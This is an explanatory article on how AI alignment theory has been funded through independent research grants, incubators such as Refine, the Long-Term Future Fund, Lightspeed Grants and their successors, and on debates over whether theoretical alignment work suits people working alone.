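# Independent research grants and theory incubators in AI alignment

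## What are independent research grants and theory incubators?

Independent research grants and theory incubators are two ways of paying people to do research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. An independent research grant is a stipend for one person to do self-directed research for a stated period. A theory incubator is a fixed-length programme that helps each member of a small cohort develop their own research agenda, a line of questions with a reason why answering them would help with alignment. Both began among a small group of donors and nonprofits, many connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.

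The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund that started in 2017 and is closing in 2026, made many small grants to individuals. It also paid for Refine, an incubator that the London alignment company Conjecture ran in 2022.

### What the researchers work on

Much alignment research consists of experiments on trained models. Conceptual, or theoretical, alignment research consists of definitions, arguments and mathematics. The two differ in method, so theorists and experimenters may well study the same machine-learning systems.

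Defining "impact" is one example of the problems this research addresses. Suppose someone gives an AI system the goal of making paperclips, the field's stock example of a harmless goal that does great damage when a powerful system pursues it without limit. The owner wants a few thousand paperclips and an otherwise undisturbed world. Telling the system not to have a large impact does not help until somebody defines impact, because every action changes the world in countless small ways and only some of them matter. Alex Turner, then a third-year PhD student in computer science, wanted to know "what equation cleanly captures what it means for an agent to change its environment", as he wrote in an application reprinted in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) grant report. His own proposal, attainable utility preservation, steers an agent away from actions that would greatly change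 its ability to achieve other goals. Much of this kind of work consists of finding cases where a proposed definition gives the wrong answer and then repairing the definition.

Agent foundations is the part of conceptual research that seeks a mathematical account of agents, goals and reasoning. Daniel Demski's project, as Habryka (2019), one of the LTFF's managers, quoted it from the application, is a fair specimen. Decision theorists usually describe a rational agent as having a prior P, which gives a probability to each way the world might be, and a utility function U, which scores how well an action turns out in each world. The agent then picks the action a for which the sum of P(w) × U(a, w) over all worlds w is highest. Demski and his collaborators wanted to know how little one can assume about an agent and still arrive at this picture. Their argument went in four steps:

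1. Take one fully specified world, and assume only that the agent would prefer some of its actions there to others.
2. Apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a short list of consistency conditions on preferences, to turn those preferences into numbers. This gives a utility for each action in each world.
3. Compare options across worlds by Pareto improvement: the agent should not choose one option if another does at least as well in every world and better in some.
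4. Apply a version of the Complete Class Theorem, a result from statistics. Roughly, it states that the options left standing are the ones that some prior would recommend.

The argument therefore derives the prior, which most treatments assume at the start. Demski thought the theorem was strong enough that the group could drop one or more of the axioms in step 2 and keep the result. This work bears on alignment indirectly. Theorists hope to learn something about AI systems that nobody has built yet by finding out which assumptions force an agent to take this form.

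### Grants, incubators and mentorship programmes

John Wentworth's grant is a simple example of the solo route. In November 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave him $30,000 to build a theory of abstraction for "embedded agency", the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Demski received the same amount in the same round. Earlier that year Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo had each received $30,000 for what the fund called deconfusion research, which tries to make muddled concepts clear. The grants came with few conditions. According to the LTFF, grantees had to spend the money on the project in their application and obey any legal restrictions imposed by the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. For Kunapuli, Srinivasan and Girardo, the fund also expected researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),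 the nonprofit most closely associated with agent foundations, to assess the quality of the results, which is different from supervising the research.

An upskilling grant is a stipend for learning the field before doing research in it. For example, Orpheus Lummis received $10,000 from the LTFF in 2019. Before starting a doctorate in machine learning, Lummis planned to work through two standard textbooks, write well-known reinforcement-learning algorithms from scratch, read the alignment literature and join a reading group in Montreal. Judging such a grant by papers would be a mistake, because its product is a better-prepared person.

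In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Adam Shimi, who ran Refine, distinguished incubators from mentorship programmes. He described an incubator as working like a startup incubator, with organisers helping participants find new questions and ideas of their own rather than giving them a trusted research direction. A mentorship programme pairs each participant with a senior researcher, usually to work on that researcher's agenda. Shimi called this the "accelerated PhD model" and gave the example of SERI MATS, which began at Stanford and trains newcomers under established alignment researchers.

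The contrast rests on Shimi's argument that a newcomer who learns the field from one senior theorist also absorbs that theorist's assumptions about what the problem consists of, which makes it hard to pursue a very different direction later. But a newcomer who avoids mentors altogether gets almost no feedback, since it comes mainly from other researchers and beginners usually know none. Refine's solution was a generalist mentor who could see merits and faults in nearly any approach and was not recruiting for a particular one. Whether such a person can give feedback as useful as a specialist's is an open question, and Shimi had a stake in it because he was announcing a programme to fill the gap he described. He granted that the latest AI Safety Camp, which brings aspiring researchers together on concrete problems and which he had helped with, had also followed the accelerated PhD model. PIBBSS,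 a fellowship aimed at diversifying the field, fitted neither type.

Actual grants also fit more than one category. Joe Collman received $10,000 for a "solo project" with guidance from David Krueger, an established AI safety researcher, and listed learning the field as one of its two purposes, so the grant combined independent research, upskilling and mentorship. Vojtěch Kovařík, a mathematician and game theorist, received $43,000 for a year that he planned to spend partly on research visits to various organisations. Turner was at a university and had a teaching assistantship when he applied, and wanted the grant so he could spend more time on alignment.

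### The parts of structure

People often say the difference between the two routes is that a programme gives researchers "structure". The word covers at least seven separate things, and a researcher can have some without the others. A doctoral student normally has all seven. The table shows which ones each route provides by default.

| Part of structure | Independent research grant | Upskilling grant | Theory incubator | Mentorship programme |
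|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cohort:** peers who start together | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Mentor:** a more experienced person who regularly comments on the work | Only if the grantee finds one | Only if the grantee finds one | Yes, a generalist at Refine | Yes, usually a specialist |
| **Institution:** an organisation that takes the person in and lends its staff and contacts | No | No | Yes, while the programme lasts | Yes, while the programme lasts |
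| **Shared place:** a room where the others also work | No | No | Yes | Varies |
| **Curriculum:** reading or teaching that someone else has chosen | No | No, grantees write their own | Yes, but short (two weeks at Refine) | Varies |
| **Deadline:** a date by which there must be something to show | Weak: the money runs out | Weak: the money runs out | Yes, a final write-up | Usually |
| **Salary:** money to live on | Stipend | Stipend | Stipend, plus travel and housing at Refine | Varies |

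These entries come mostly from funders' and organisers' announcements, which are good evidence of what each route offered but poor evidence of what people received. For example, a listed mentor may have had little time, and a grantee without an official cohort may have had many friends in the field. The incubator column relies heavily on Refine. The entries for mentorship programmes are the least precise because those programmes vary considerably.

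Grants and incubators both pay a stipend that ends on a known date, and neither comes with a permanent job. Because both provide money, pay itself is unlikely to explain much of any difference in their results, though its amount and duration might. The effects of the other parts are harder to separate. Refine's participants got a cohort, a mentor, a host, a shared place, a short curriculum and a deadline all at once, so even a clear success would not show which of the six mattered.

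Some solo grantees had already taken part in a cohort programme. Wentworth had recently attended MIRI's summer fellows programme when he won his grant, and Demski had attended it twice. Habryka reported that Demski's decision-theory paper began as discussions at the 2018 session, and Demski described it as collaborative. An independent project can therefore begin in a group, with the grant paying for work done after the programme ends.

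### A short chronology

- **2017:** The LTFF starts.
- **November 2018:** The fund pays out $95,500. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) report lists a summer school, a forecasting community, a one-day meeting and two research organisations, and no stipend for solo research.
- **March and April 2019:** After an unexpected donation of about $715,000, the fund makes a much larger round of $875,150 to 21 recipients, several of them individuals working alone.
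- **November 2019:** A further round pays $466,000 to 15 recipients.
- **August to October 2022:** Refine runs its first cohort, of five people. By November 2025 the editors of the AI Alignment Forum's *Refine* entry were writing about the incubator in the past tense.
- **7 June 2023:** Lightspeed Grants opens with a budget of $5 million. Habryka (2023), in *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, invited requests of any size from $5,000 to $5 million.
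- **11 August 2026:** EA Funds, the body that ran the LTFF, launches a successor, a date that the EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* page records. The LTFF's managers announce its closure the same day.

Solo theory received a small share of this money, even in the rounds that favoured individuals. The four alignment-theory grants of spring 2019, to Turner, Kunapuli, Srinivasan and Girardo, totalled $120,000, or about 14% of that round. Wentworth's and Demski's grants made up about 13% of the November total. The rest went to organisations, events, forecasting projects, biosecurity and other work. By the time it closed, the fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of roughly $42,000, but that total covers much more than solo theory.

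Individuals can still get grants despite the closure of the LTFF. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's managers said that they wanted to step back and that other grantmakers had since set up large programmes in the same area. The lead manager added that grants to individuals, like other unusual kinds of grant, had been legally complex for the Centre for Effective Altruism. About $2.8 million of the remaining balance was to go to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform from the organisation behind Lightspeed Grants. About $0.9 million was to go to the successor fund. Lightcone Commons has already decided its first round. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, the managers also plan to allocate the last of the money in late 2026. The successor makes early-stage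 grants to individuals and organisations, typically between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page.

### Two questions about the routes

Funders and would-be theorists therefore still have to choose between these routes, which raises two questions. The first is which route has produced better theoretical work. People disagree about what counts as better. Habryka, for example, thought research on impact measures was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems, but he recommended Turner's grant, relying on other researchers who disagreed with him. The second is how much motivation, money and time researchers lose by working alone, including months spent on ideas that a colleague could have refuted in an afternoon. Nobody appears to have run a controlled comparison, so the answers have to come from funders' reports and from what grantees and participants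 wrote afterwards.

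## How have funders decided whom to pay to work alone?

Funders who pay people to do alignment theory alone have mostly judged the person, because they often could not assess the theory or did not believe in it. The LTFF provides the most evidence, because its managers published their reasons for many grants and argued with critics online. But the managers were describing their own decisions, and they explained acceptances much better than refusals.

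### From application to payment

Until 2021 the LTFF ran three rounds a year, with about 50 applications in each. In 2019 its managers entered votes and suggested sums in a shared spreadsheet, and any one of them could veto a grant. Asya Bergal, who became chair in February 2021, replaced the rounds with rolling applications, so that people could apply whenever they needed money. After that an application went roughly as follows:

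1. The chair assigned it to one of the managers, most of whom had other jobs and gave the fund between 3 and 10 hours a week. Some applications got a desk rejection, a refusal without a full evaluation.
2. The manager looked into the applicant and the project, often by asking people who knew the work.
3. The manager compared the grant with the fund's bar, the least promising grant it was still willing to make.
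4. The chair gave a second opinion. For most applications nobody else looked.
5. The fund settled the size of the stipend and paid it.

Step 3 often involved little formal calculation. One manager guessed that he and his colleagues wrote out a cost-effectiveness estimate for 5 to 20% of grants. Another had made such estimates for whole classes of grant, including grants to independent researchers, and then used rules of thumb for individual cases. A third described comparing each application with a "break-even" grant, one only just worth making. If the break-even grant costs $30,000 and an applicant asks for $45,000, the manager asks whether two grants like the applicant's would do more good than three break-even grants, since either set would cost $90,000. This avoids putting a number on the value of research, but it requires a consistent sense of what a break-even grant achieves. That sense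 seems hard to acquire for theoretical work that may take years to prove useful.

The bar for funding also rose when money became scarcer in late 2022, after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a large donor to this field. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimated in *April 2023* that 28% of the grants they had made earlier in 2022 would have failed the new bar. By mid-2023 they had put on hold about the bottom 40% of the grants that passed it. Two equally good applicants could therefore get different answers depending on when they applied.

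Habryka started stipends at 30% below what the person could earn in industry. He also thought self-employed people should get 20 to 40% more than employees, to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. If both rules apply, someone who could earn $150,000 in industry would get between $126,000 and $147,000. He wanted to pay enough to keep talented people from taking industry jobs, but not so much that the fund attracted people looking for easy money with little supervision. When a reader asked why the fund did not base stipends on academic pay, another replied that professors are partly rewarded with prestige and tenure, which a fund cannot offer.

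Funders seem to have done little follow-up after paying grantees. Habryka worried about grantees who could get by without much visible progress, which suggests that managers did not watch them closely. The most effective check was probably the next application, since grantees who wanted more money had to show what the last grant had paid for. When a reader asked in 2023 what share of people with upskilling grants were doing useful work a few years later, the managers had no public figures. Some light internal checks had led them to think the grants were often useful, and they were arranging retrospective evaluations, mostly with outside groups.

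### Paying for theory the manager doubts

Two of Habryka's write-ups in the report by Bergal and colleagues illustrate how a fund manager decides on theory grants. The first concerns Vanessa Kosoy, who uses the mathematical theory of learning to study alignment. The fund gave her $100,000 to cover half her stipend for two years, and MIRI paid the other half. Habryka had engaged little with the core of her agenda, which he found very technical, and he had met nobody who could explain it to him fairly simply. He relied on good references and on her comments in other online discussions, which he thought showed a deep understanding of the alignment problem. He warned readers not to put much trust in his predictions about what the work would achieve, because he was largely deferring to others.

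The second concerns Alex Turner, whose research on impact measures the fund had supported in 2019. By 2023 Habryka was recommending $220,000 for a year of full-time work, after three smaller individual grants and one to a team that Turner led. Habryka could follow the research but disagreed with much of its direction. Even so, he thought the grants to Turner were probably among the best the fund had made in recent years. Turner kept producing more insight than Habryka expected from approaches he had thought fruitless. Habryka argued that funders should be more eager to reward work that shows them to be partly wrong than work whose effects they already feel sure of.

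This is a sensible rule for a funder who knows that experts disagree about which theory matters. It works best once someone has a record, but Turner's record began with a grant that Habryka recommended on other people's judgement. The rule also doesn't screen out researchers who are merely good at being interesting. We can't tell from these two cases how often that happens, because both grantees already had strong reputations and the managers published no comparable account of the people they refused.

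### How many applicants got money

The fund grew quickly after the change to rolling applications. The periods below overlap, and the averages are simple divisions.

| Period | Applications | Grants | Money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | about $1.3 million | about $38,000 |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | about $9.1 million | about $35,000 |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | not stated | 327 | $12.16 million paid | about $37,000 |
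| 2017 to 2026 | not stated | more than 820 | just under $35 million | about $42,000 |

The number of grants rose nearly eightfold while the average grant hardly changed, so most of the fund's growth went into making more small grants.

People have calculated its acceptance rates in different ways. Dividing grants by applications gives 16% for 2020 and 30% for the year to March 2023. Bergal and colleagues gave much higher rates for the sixteen months to April 2023, 37.4% of all applications or 50.0% excluding desk rejections. These rates imply about 870 and 650 applications, but the monthly averages in the same report, 69 in 2022 and 90 in 2023, suggest that nearly 1,200 arrived. The published rates most likely leave out applications that were still undecided or had been withdrawn. The figure near 30% is probably the better estimate of an applicant's chance of getting funded.

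These rates are not specific to solo theorists. The total also covers forecasting platforms, workshops, podcasts and meetups, and a manager may well have judged an unknown applicant with a theory more harshly than the average one.

The growth strained a group of part-time managers. The median reply took 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, but the mean over the fund's whole history was 54, because a few applicants waited very long. One reported applying at the end of April 2023 and emailing twice over four months without an answer. Bergal accepted much of the blame. She thought people with other main jobs and no formal manager could not reliably keep track of so many deadlines, and that rolling applications had made this worse. The managers also talked to one another less, and she said the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". She still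 defended rolling applications, saying they let the fund hear about projects that other funders would have missed. This is plausible, but it is her impression, and she gave no count of such projects.

### Networks and conflicts of interest

Managers can rely on references only when applicants have them. Readers raised this problem in 2019, soon after the fund began making many grants to individuals. One noticed that almost none of the people with solo alignment grants in the spring and summer rounds had a visible online presence. Turner was one of two exceptions. This reader would have started with people who wrote good posts and comments on LessWrong, the forum where much alignment theory first appears, and named John Wentworth and Steve Byrnes among others.

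Habryka answered that he was just as keen to fund such people but that few of them had applied. Some of the existing grants had come about because Alex Zhu, another manager, had spent a lot of time meeting people interested in alignment. Another commenter added that most alignment researchers rarely posted on the forum. One of the people the reader had named replied that the fund had turned them down in the previous round, after a low-effort application with no public posts or references to support it. The applicant knew few researchers and so had nobody to ask for a reference. Wentworth won his grant in the next round, in November 2019.

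These exchanges suggest that people got solo funding at the time either by writing in public or by knowing people the managers trusted. Managers had little basis for judging an applicant with neither public writing nor such contacts, however good the idea. This is a weakness in a route that is supposed to be open to people outside institutions.

Another reader asked in 2019 how the managers handled conflicts of interest. Habryka replied that they noted possible conflicts in the spreadsheet and then decided together whether the manager concerned should withdraw from the vote. So far they had always agreed with that manager's own view on whether to withdraw. They had no precise definition of a conflict, and the Centre for Effective Altruism was drafting a stricter policy.

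In 2023 a former manager, who had left because of work caused by the FTX collapse, said they had not come back partly because they were sceptical of moving money "primarily within existing social circles with relatively little supervision". By then outsiders also had less to check, because Bergal had stopped requiring detailed write-ups and public reporting of every grant. She cared more about making good grants than about informing the public. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees, about one in six, asked to stay out of the public reports. They received $1.41 million, roughly 12% of the money, and most of their grants were small. The managers defended the option mainly for people early in their careers who did not want the association on their record.

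### Should anyone be paid to work alone for long?

The managers disagreed about solo research. Adam Gleave, who served on the fund for part of Bergal's time, tended to apply "a fairly high bar to long-term independent research". When a commenter took this to mean that the managers were sceptical of independent researchers, Habryka called the summary inaccurate and said he knew of almost no other funder that had supported as many. He worried that independent research is a trap for certain people, who waste their abilities on it and sometimes have a very bad time. He thought this justified care with each additional grant, even though he expected independent research overall to produce many excellent results.

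The commenter replied that the managers had no data to justify their hesitation and were overlooking the alternative, graduate school. Research on the mental health of doctoral students has found that graduate school also harms people, and it lasts five to ten times as long as a typical grant. By this argument, a fund that hesitates over a solo grant should hesitate five to ten times as much before paying for a graduate student.

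Habryka agreed with part of this, and said he was even more reluctant to recommend graduate school than independent research. The managers' side argued that risk does not rise in proportion to a programme's length, because many people leave a PhD that does not suit them. The commenter accepted this, and suggested telling solo grantees that they could stop at any time and return the remaining money. The fund had probably done so a few times, though nobody had checked.

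The risk of funding someone to work alone depends largely on how soon they find out that the work is going badly. A doctoral student has a supervisor and examinations, while a solo grantee may have no such check until the money runs out. A year alone could therefore be riskier than a year of a PhD, even if the whole PhD is riskier than the grant. Short grants limit the damage but bring their own uncertainty, and researchers' accounts of that deserve separate treatment. Nobody in this discussion had figures on how solo grantees had fared, so it shows what the managers feared but gives very little evidence of how often it happened.

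### How the S-Process divides money

The LTFF pooled donations and let one group of managers spend them. The S-Process was designed for several funders who want to keep control of their own money. Without coordination, such funders often wait to see if someone else will pay first, or accidentally pay for the same thing twice. Under the S-Process, each evaluator draws a curve for every project showing the value of the next dollar at each level of funding. The curve usually falls, because the first months of a stipend matter more than the last. Each funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, which determine how much money each evaluator distributes.

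A computer program then does the rest. For Lightspeed Grants, Habryka described the calculation as a loop:

1. Work out what each evaluator would fund if nobody else were taking part.
2. Find the dollars that several evaluators gave to the same project. Split that cost equally and refund the excess. If four evaluators each gave the same $1,000, each gets back $750.
3. Let each evaluator spend the refund on the next best thing on their own list.
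4. Repeat until there is almost nothing left to refund.

In this invented example, a funder has $100,000 and trusts two evaluators, Ann with 60% of it and Ben with 40%. The evaluators are considering a solo theorist's stipend, a workshop and a textbook. The curves fall in steps of $20,000, and neither evaluator wants to go beyond the steps listed. Each number is the value an evaluator puts on a dollar at that step.

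| Step | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Theorist, first $20,000 | 10 | 8 |
| Theorist, second $20,000 | 7 | 3 |
| Workshop, first $20,000 | 8 | 4 |
| Textbook, first $20,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Textbook, second $20,000 | 2 | 6 |

With $60,000, Ann funds her three highest steps, giving $40,000 to the theorist and $20,000 to the workshop. With $40,000, Ben gives $20,000 each to the textbook and the theorist. If the process stopped there, the theorist would get $60,000, more than either evaluator wanted.

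Both have paid for the theorist's first $20,000, so each gets back $10,000. Ann's next choice is the textbook's first step and Ben's is its second, so they each put $10,000 there. Now they overlap on the textbook's first $10,000 and each gets back $5,000, which they spend on the textbook again. The refunds keep halving, to $2,500, then $1,250 and so on, and the totals settle here:

| Project | From Ann | From Ben | Total |
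|---|---|---|---|
| Theorist | $30,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Workshop | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Textbook | $10,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |

Ann alone funded the theorist's second $20,000, although Ben ranked it last. For a solo theorist, it matters most that one convinced evaluator with enough money can fund a grant, whereas in 2019 a single LTFF manager could block one. The method therefore suits work on which informed people disagree, but it offers no protection when the one convinced evaluator is wrong.

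Lightcone Commons instead splits shared costs in proportion to budgets. Ann would then pay $12,000 of the theorist's first $20,000 and Ben $8,000, but the three projects in this example would still receive the same totals. In practice, the curves can also change. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has used the method longest, evaluators discuss and revise their ratings until the end of the last meeting, and funders can adjust their final amounts.

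### Lightspeed Grants

Lightspeed Grants used this method to try to fund applicants faster, and individuals could apply. After more than five years of making grants, Habryka thought applicants wrote too much and waited too long. His form was meant to take one or two hours. Applicants would hear back within 60 days, or within 14 if they asked for a "venture grant", which a smaller group could make without waiting for the full round. Five evaluators worked on the main round. The main funder was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who also paid for much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

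The organisers nearly kept their promises. More than 200 applicants chose the faster option as well as the main round. In late July the organisers told them that final decisions would come on 14 August, a week or two later than first planned. Habryka later recalled that everyone had heard about venture grants within two weeks, and one outside commenter thought the round was much better managed than the LTFF's slow decision-making that year. However, one applicant waited months because the decision email had bounced.

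Lightspeed gave away about twice its advertised $5 million. Its results appeared only in a table from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which included $9.62 million of Lightspeed's recommendations in a total of $21.29 million. Habryka said that Lightspeed should have published its own table as well, and that a retrospective might follow. The joint table shows who received money, but not what solo researchers did with it.

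There was no second round, mostly because of the cost of running one. Donors were willing to fund the grants, but nobody was willing to fund the work of choosing them. The five evaluators received $20,000 each. The organisers also spent about eight months of staff time, much of it Habryka's own, which he valued at around $700,000 a year. He estimated that regular rounds would need about $500,000 a year for operations. Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest funder, had told his organisation that it would pay only for its work on LessWrong. A lawsuit from FTX also made it harder to hand out millions of dollars.

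### After the LTFF

In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh, the LTFF's last head, listed grants to individuals among the legally complex ones that took a disproportionate amount of time. Part of the difficulty is that a US charity has to show that a private person's stipend serves the public. When someone asked whether Lightspeed could support a person, Habryka answered that it could, provided the person did enough visible public good to justify the salary to the tax authorities. That is harder to show for solo theory, which may produce only notes for a year. Parikh found that he was increasingly fitting his choices to what the Centre for Effective Altruism could handle, and he no longer wanted to accept that tradeoff.

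He also defended the part-time model that Bergal had blamed for the delays. He argued that people who spend most of their week running organisations or doing research keep a better sense of what matters than full-time grantmakers do. The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, instead has a full-time team under Lowe Lundin. The LTFF's record gives good reason to expect the new fund to be faster, but it is unknown whether it will choose better grants, and speed and good selection may conflict.

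Individuals can apply to the new fund at any time, but solo theorists are not its main focus. In its launch announcement, the fund argued that the field already has plenty of fellowships and upskilling grants for individuals but lacks organisations. It expects most grants to achieve little and a few to do enough good to make up for the rest. Its $0.9 million of starting money would cover roughly 20 grants of the old fund's average size. The managers promised a first quarterly report before the end of 2026, so it will be some time before the fund has a track record. Giving What We Can says on its *Effective Altruism Funds* page that it has not yet evaluated the fund.

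Lightcone Commons continues Lightspeed's work and charges funders 5% on top of their grants, of which 2% goes to evaluators and 3% to the platform. On a $20 million round, the platform's share would be about $600,000 before discounts, more than Habryka had said he needed to run Lightspeed for a year. Lightcone Commons expected $15 million to $25 million for the first round. Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, offered about $5 million, and the LTFF about $2 million. Applications closed on 23 August 2026, and Lightcone Commons has since published a report on the round.

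The new platform has several attractions for a person working alone. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* page confirms that individuals can apply and that the platform will provide a charitable sponsor if their work qualifies. A designated grantor can pay someone immediately, and if the next full round backs the same project, the first dollars reimburse the grantor. Two of the confirmed evaluators, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, come from MIRI, so at least some evaluators should understand agent foundations proposals. Applicants in Russia and India will probably get nothing, because sending money there is hard. Personal ties between funders and recipients also remain a worry. When the LTFF announced that much of its remaining money would go through a platform run by one of its own managers, Lightcone waived its fees on that money. A reader pointed out that fees were the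 smaller issue, since in so small a field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

The largest new source of money for theory is the Alignment Project, run by the British government's AI Security Institute. In February 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, with a second round due that summer. By then the fund had reached £27 million. OpenAI explained its $7.5 million contribution in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which listed computational complexity, game theory, information theory and cryptography among the project's subjects. It argued that outside researchers should do conceptual work that might still matter if today's methods stop working.

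"Independent" means something different here, however. OpenAI used it for teams outside the companies that build the most advanced models, which would include a university group. Individual grants usually run from £50,000 to £1 million, so even the smallest is larger than the LTFF's average. Successful applicants may also get computing power, and Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* adds that the institute's scientists mentor them. Expert reviewers assess the proposals before anyone gets money. The Alignment Project thus provides several things that a solo grant doesn't, but a newcomer with a half-formed idea and no collaborators would probably find it much harder to get into than the LTFF was.

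## Does theoretical alignment research suit people working alone?

Defenders of solo theory usually argue that nobody agrees on the field's methods, that the work costs little, and that senior researchers may pass on their own blind spots. These arguments tend to mix together three claims: that theorists need to choose their own questions, that they need solitude, and that they need no employer or university. But a tenured professor can choose their own questions at a university, and a self-employed researcher may talk to colleagues every day.

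Most of the evidence is argument and personal experience from people who tend to favour the route they know. John Wentworth lived on grants, Adam Shimi ran an incubator, and Ryan Kidd helps run MATS, the mentorship programme that began as SERI MATS.

### Wentworth's case for independence

Wentworth set out his view in a guide for people who wanted to become independent alignment researchers, as he had. His argument has four steps:

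1. Nobody yet has the right concepts for thinking about alignment or agency, let alone the answers.
2. Finding those concepts is therefore a central part of the research.
3. People committed to the strategy of a senior researcher or an organisation are badly placed to find new ones.
4. Independent researchers have no such commitment, so they suit this field unusually well.

Wentworth called the field "preparadigmatic", a term from the work of the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn's example was optics before Newton, when writers on light had no shared starting point.

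One reader accepted step 1 but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. The reader argued that if the field lacks agreed methods, researchers should solve concrete technical problems until it has some, because people who work only on research agendas may get little done. The reader also knew of respected researchers in other fields who avoided alignment because they could not tell whether they were making progress, and recommended finding a good academic supervisor, even one who did not work on AI safety.

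Steps 3 and 4 depend on what "independent" means. Wentworth pointed out that some self-employed researchers have mentors or work within an organisation's programme, so they are independent for tax purposes but not in the sense his argument depends on. Grantees also have to please a funder, though he expected funders to be tolerant. In a conversation with Evan Hubinger, a researcher who evaluated grants, the two guessed they would rank applications very differently but mostly agree on which ones deserved any money. Wentworth's reason was that there was enough money to back ideas the evaluator thought were probably wrong. That stopped being true when the LTFF raised its bar for funding in late 2022, so a solo theorist's freedom from direction seems to depend partly on how much money there is.

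The guide does not recommend working in isolation. Wentworth told newcomers to read other people's work, ask questions in the comments, and publish the reasoning behind their choices with plenty of examples. He saw explaining ideas to people with very different assumptions as a central part of the job.

Wentworth thought researchers probably needed broad graduate-level knowledge but not a PhD. His own ideas about agency drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. A seventh-year doctoral student replied that PhD programmes start fairly broad and then become very narrow, and advised treating only the first couple of years as preparation. Wentworth agreed, joking that dropping out of a PhD was one of the field's most widely recognised credentials. On this view, theorists can work outside institutions after their early graduate training.

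Theory is also cheap and can be done almost anywhere, because a theorist mostly needs time, a notebook and access to other people's writing. Steve Byrnes, who took up alignment as a hobby in 2019, looked for a grant partly because he did not want to move to a city where an organisation could employ him. This supports the claim that theorists don't need an institution for equipment, but not that they don't need one at all. In a discussion of stipends, one participant noted that paying people to do their own research costs much less than paying for research that also needs oversight, because mentors and managers are scarce. Some of the saving therefore comes from leaving out the supervision that critics say solo researchers lack.

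### Mentors and inherited assumptions

Shimi's complaint that mentorship narrows newcomers' ideas was part of a longer argument in his announcement for Conjecture. He thought that none of the existing approaches looked likely to solve alignment fully, and that many important answers in difficult sciences had come from varied partial attempts, which somebody might later combine, rather than from "one lone genius". He concluded that the field needed many more people with different approaches. He thought mentorship would not supply them, so some newcomers needed another way in.

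The historical premise is plausible but hard to test. Shimi pointed to studies of electrolysis and early atomic theory, two fields that succeeded, but fewer historians probably study fields where people tried many approaches and made no progress.

He offered no evidence that mentored researchers stay close to their mentors' ideas, and Kidd's experience suggests they may not. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd wrote that a common path through MATS is to try a topic that several experts consider worthwhile, learn that subfield deeply, and pick up a shallow understanding of a dozen others from peers. Kidd also thought that new directions often emerge while people are working on old ones. Comparing former participants' research topics with their mentors' would help settle this, but neither man offered such a comparison.

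Shimi's argument supports letting researchers work without direction, but if anything it counts against working alone. Combining partial attempts requires reading other people's, and Shimi gave every participant in Refine a mentor.

The best argument for working alone is that the whole community shares assumptions, which spread through ordinary conversation even without mentors. A commenter on *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*, a 2024 report from MATS, summarized this position as funding outsiders to work with little interaction or feedback, in the hope that they would develop ideas free of the community's biases. The commenter thought this worth doing if resources were unlimited.

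But newcomers have usually absorbed many of those assumptions before they apply for money. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a theorist who writes as tsvibt, had worked on the hard part of alignment for about a decade. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, he told readers to assume they were already deferring to others on many important questions. Someone who learned the field from LessWrong does not lose its assumptions by avoiding the people there, and could even keep them longer, because nobody is around to point them out.

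### Finding out that an idea is wrong

The main argument against working alone is that theorists depend more than experimenters do on other people to challenge their assumptions. An experimenter can run a test that exposes a mistaken idea, but a theorist's proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Demski's group, for example, could prove that certain consistency conditions lead to a prior and still be wrong to think that those conditions are useful for understanding future AI systems.

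Benson-Tilsen thought theorists had other checks. In the comments on *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*, someone asked how he got feedback from reality about his theories. He answered that human minds are the only minds available to study, and that introspection, meaning careful thinking about thinking, wanting and acting, gives the best access to them. The commenter replied that their own brain constantly misled them. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this made the work hard but said it was still feedback.

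He also relied on arguments that rule things out, such as arguments that any solution must deal with a certain difficulty or that a certain property is impossible. One good argument like this can eliminate a whole class of approaches. People can produce such arguments alone, but a mistaken one would lead them to discard good ideas, so outside criticism matters here too.

Kidd quoted an example that shows the difficulty, while disputing the lesson drawn from it. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same time on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. He gets some small, tangible results and feels that he is making progress. The example is meant to show that Alice learned more,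 even though Bob has more results. Another commenter objected that Alice's problem might have no solution in the worst case and still be solvable for the AI systems people actually build, so she may have given up too early. If Alice and Bob worked alone, neither would be likely to hear the criticism they most needed.

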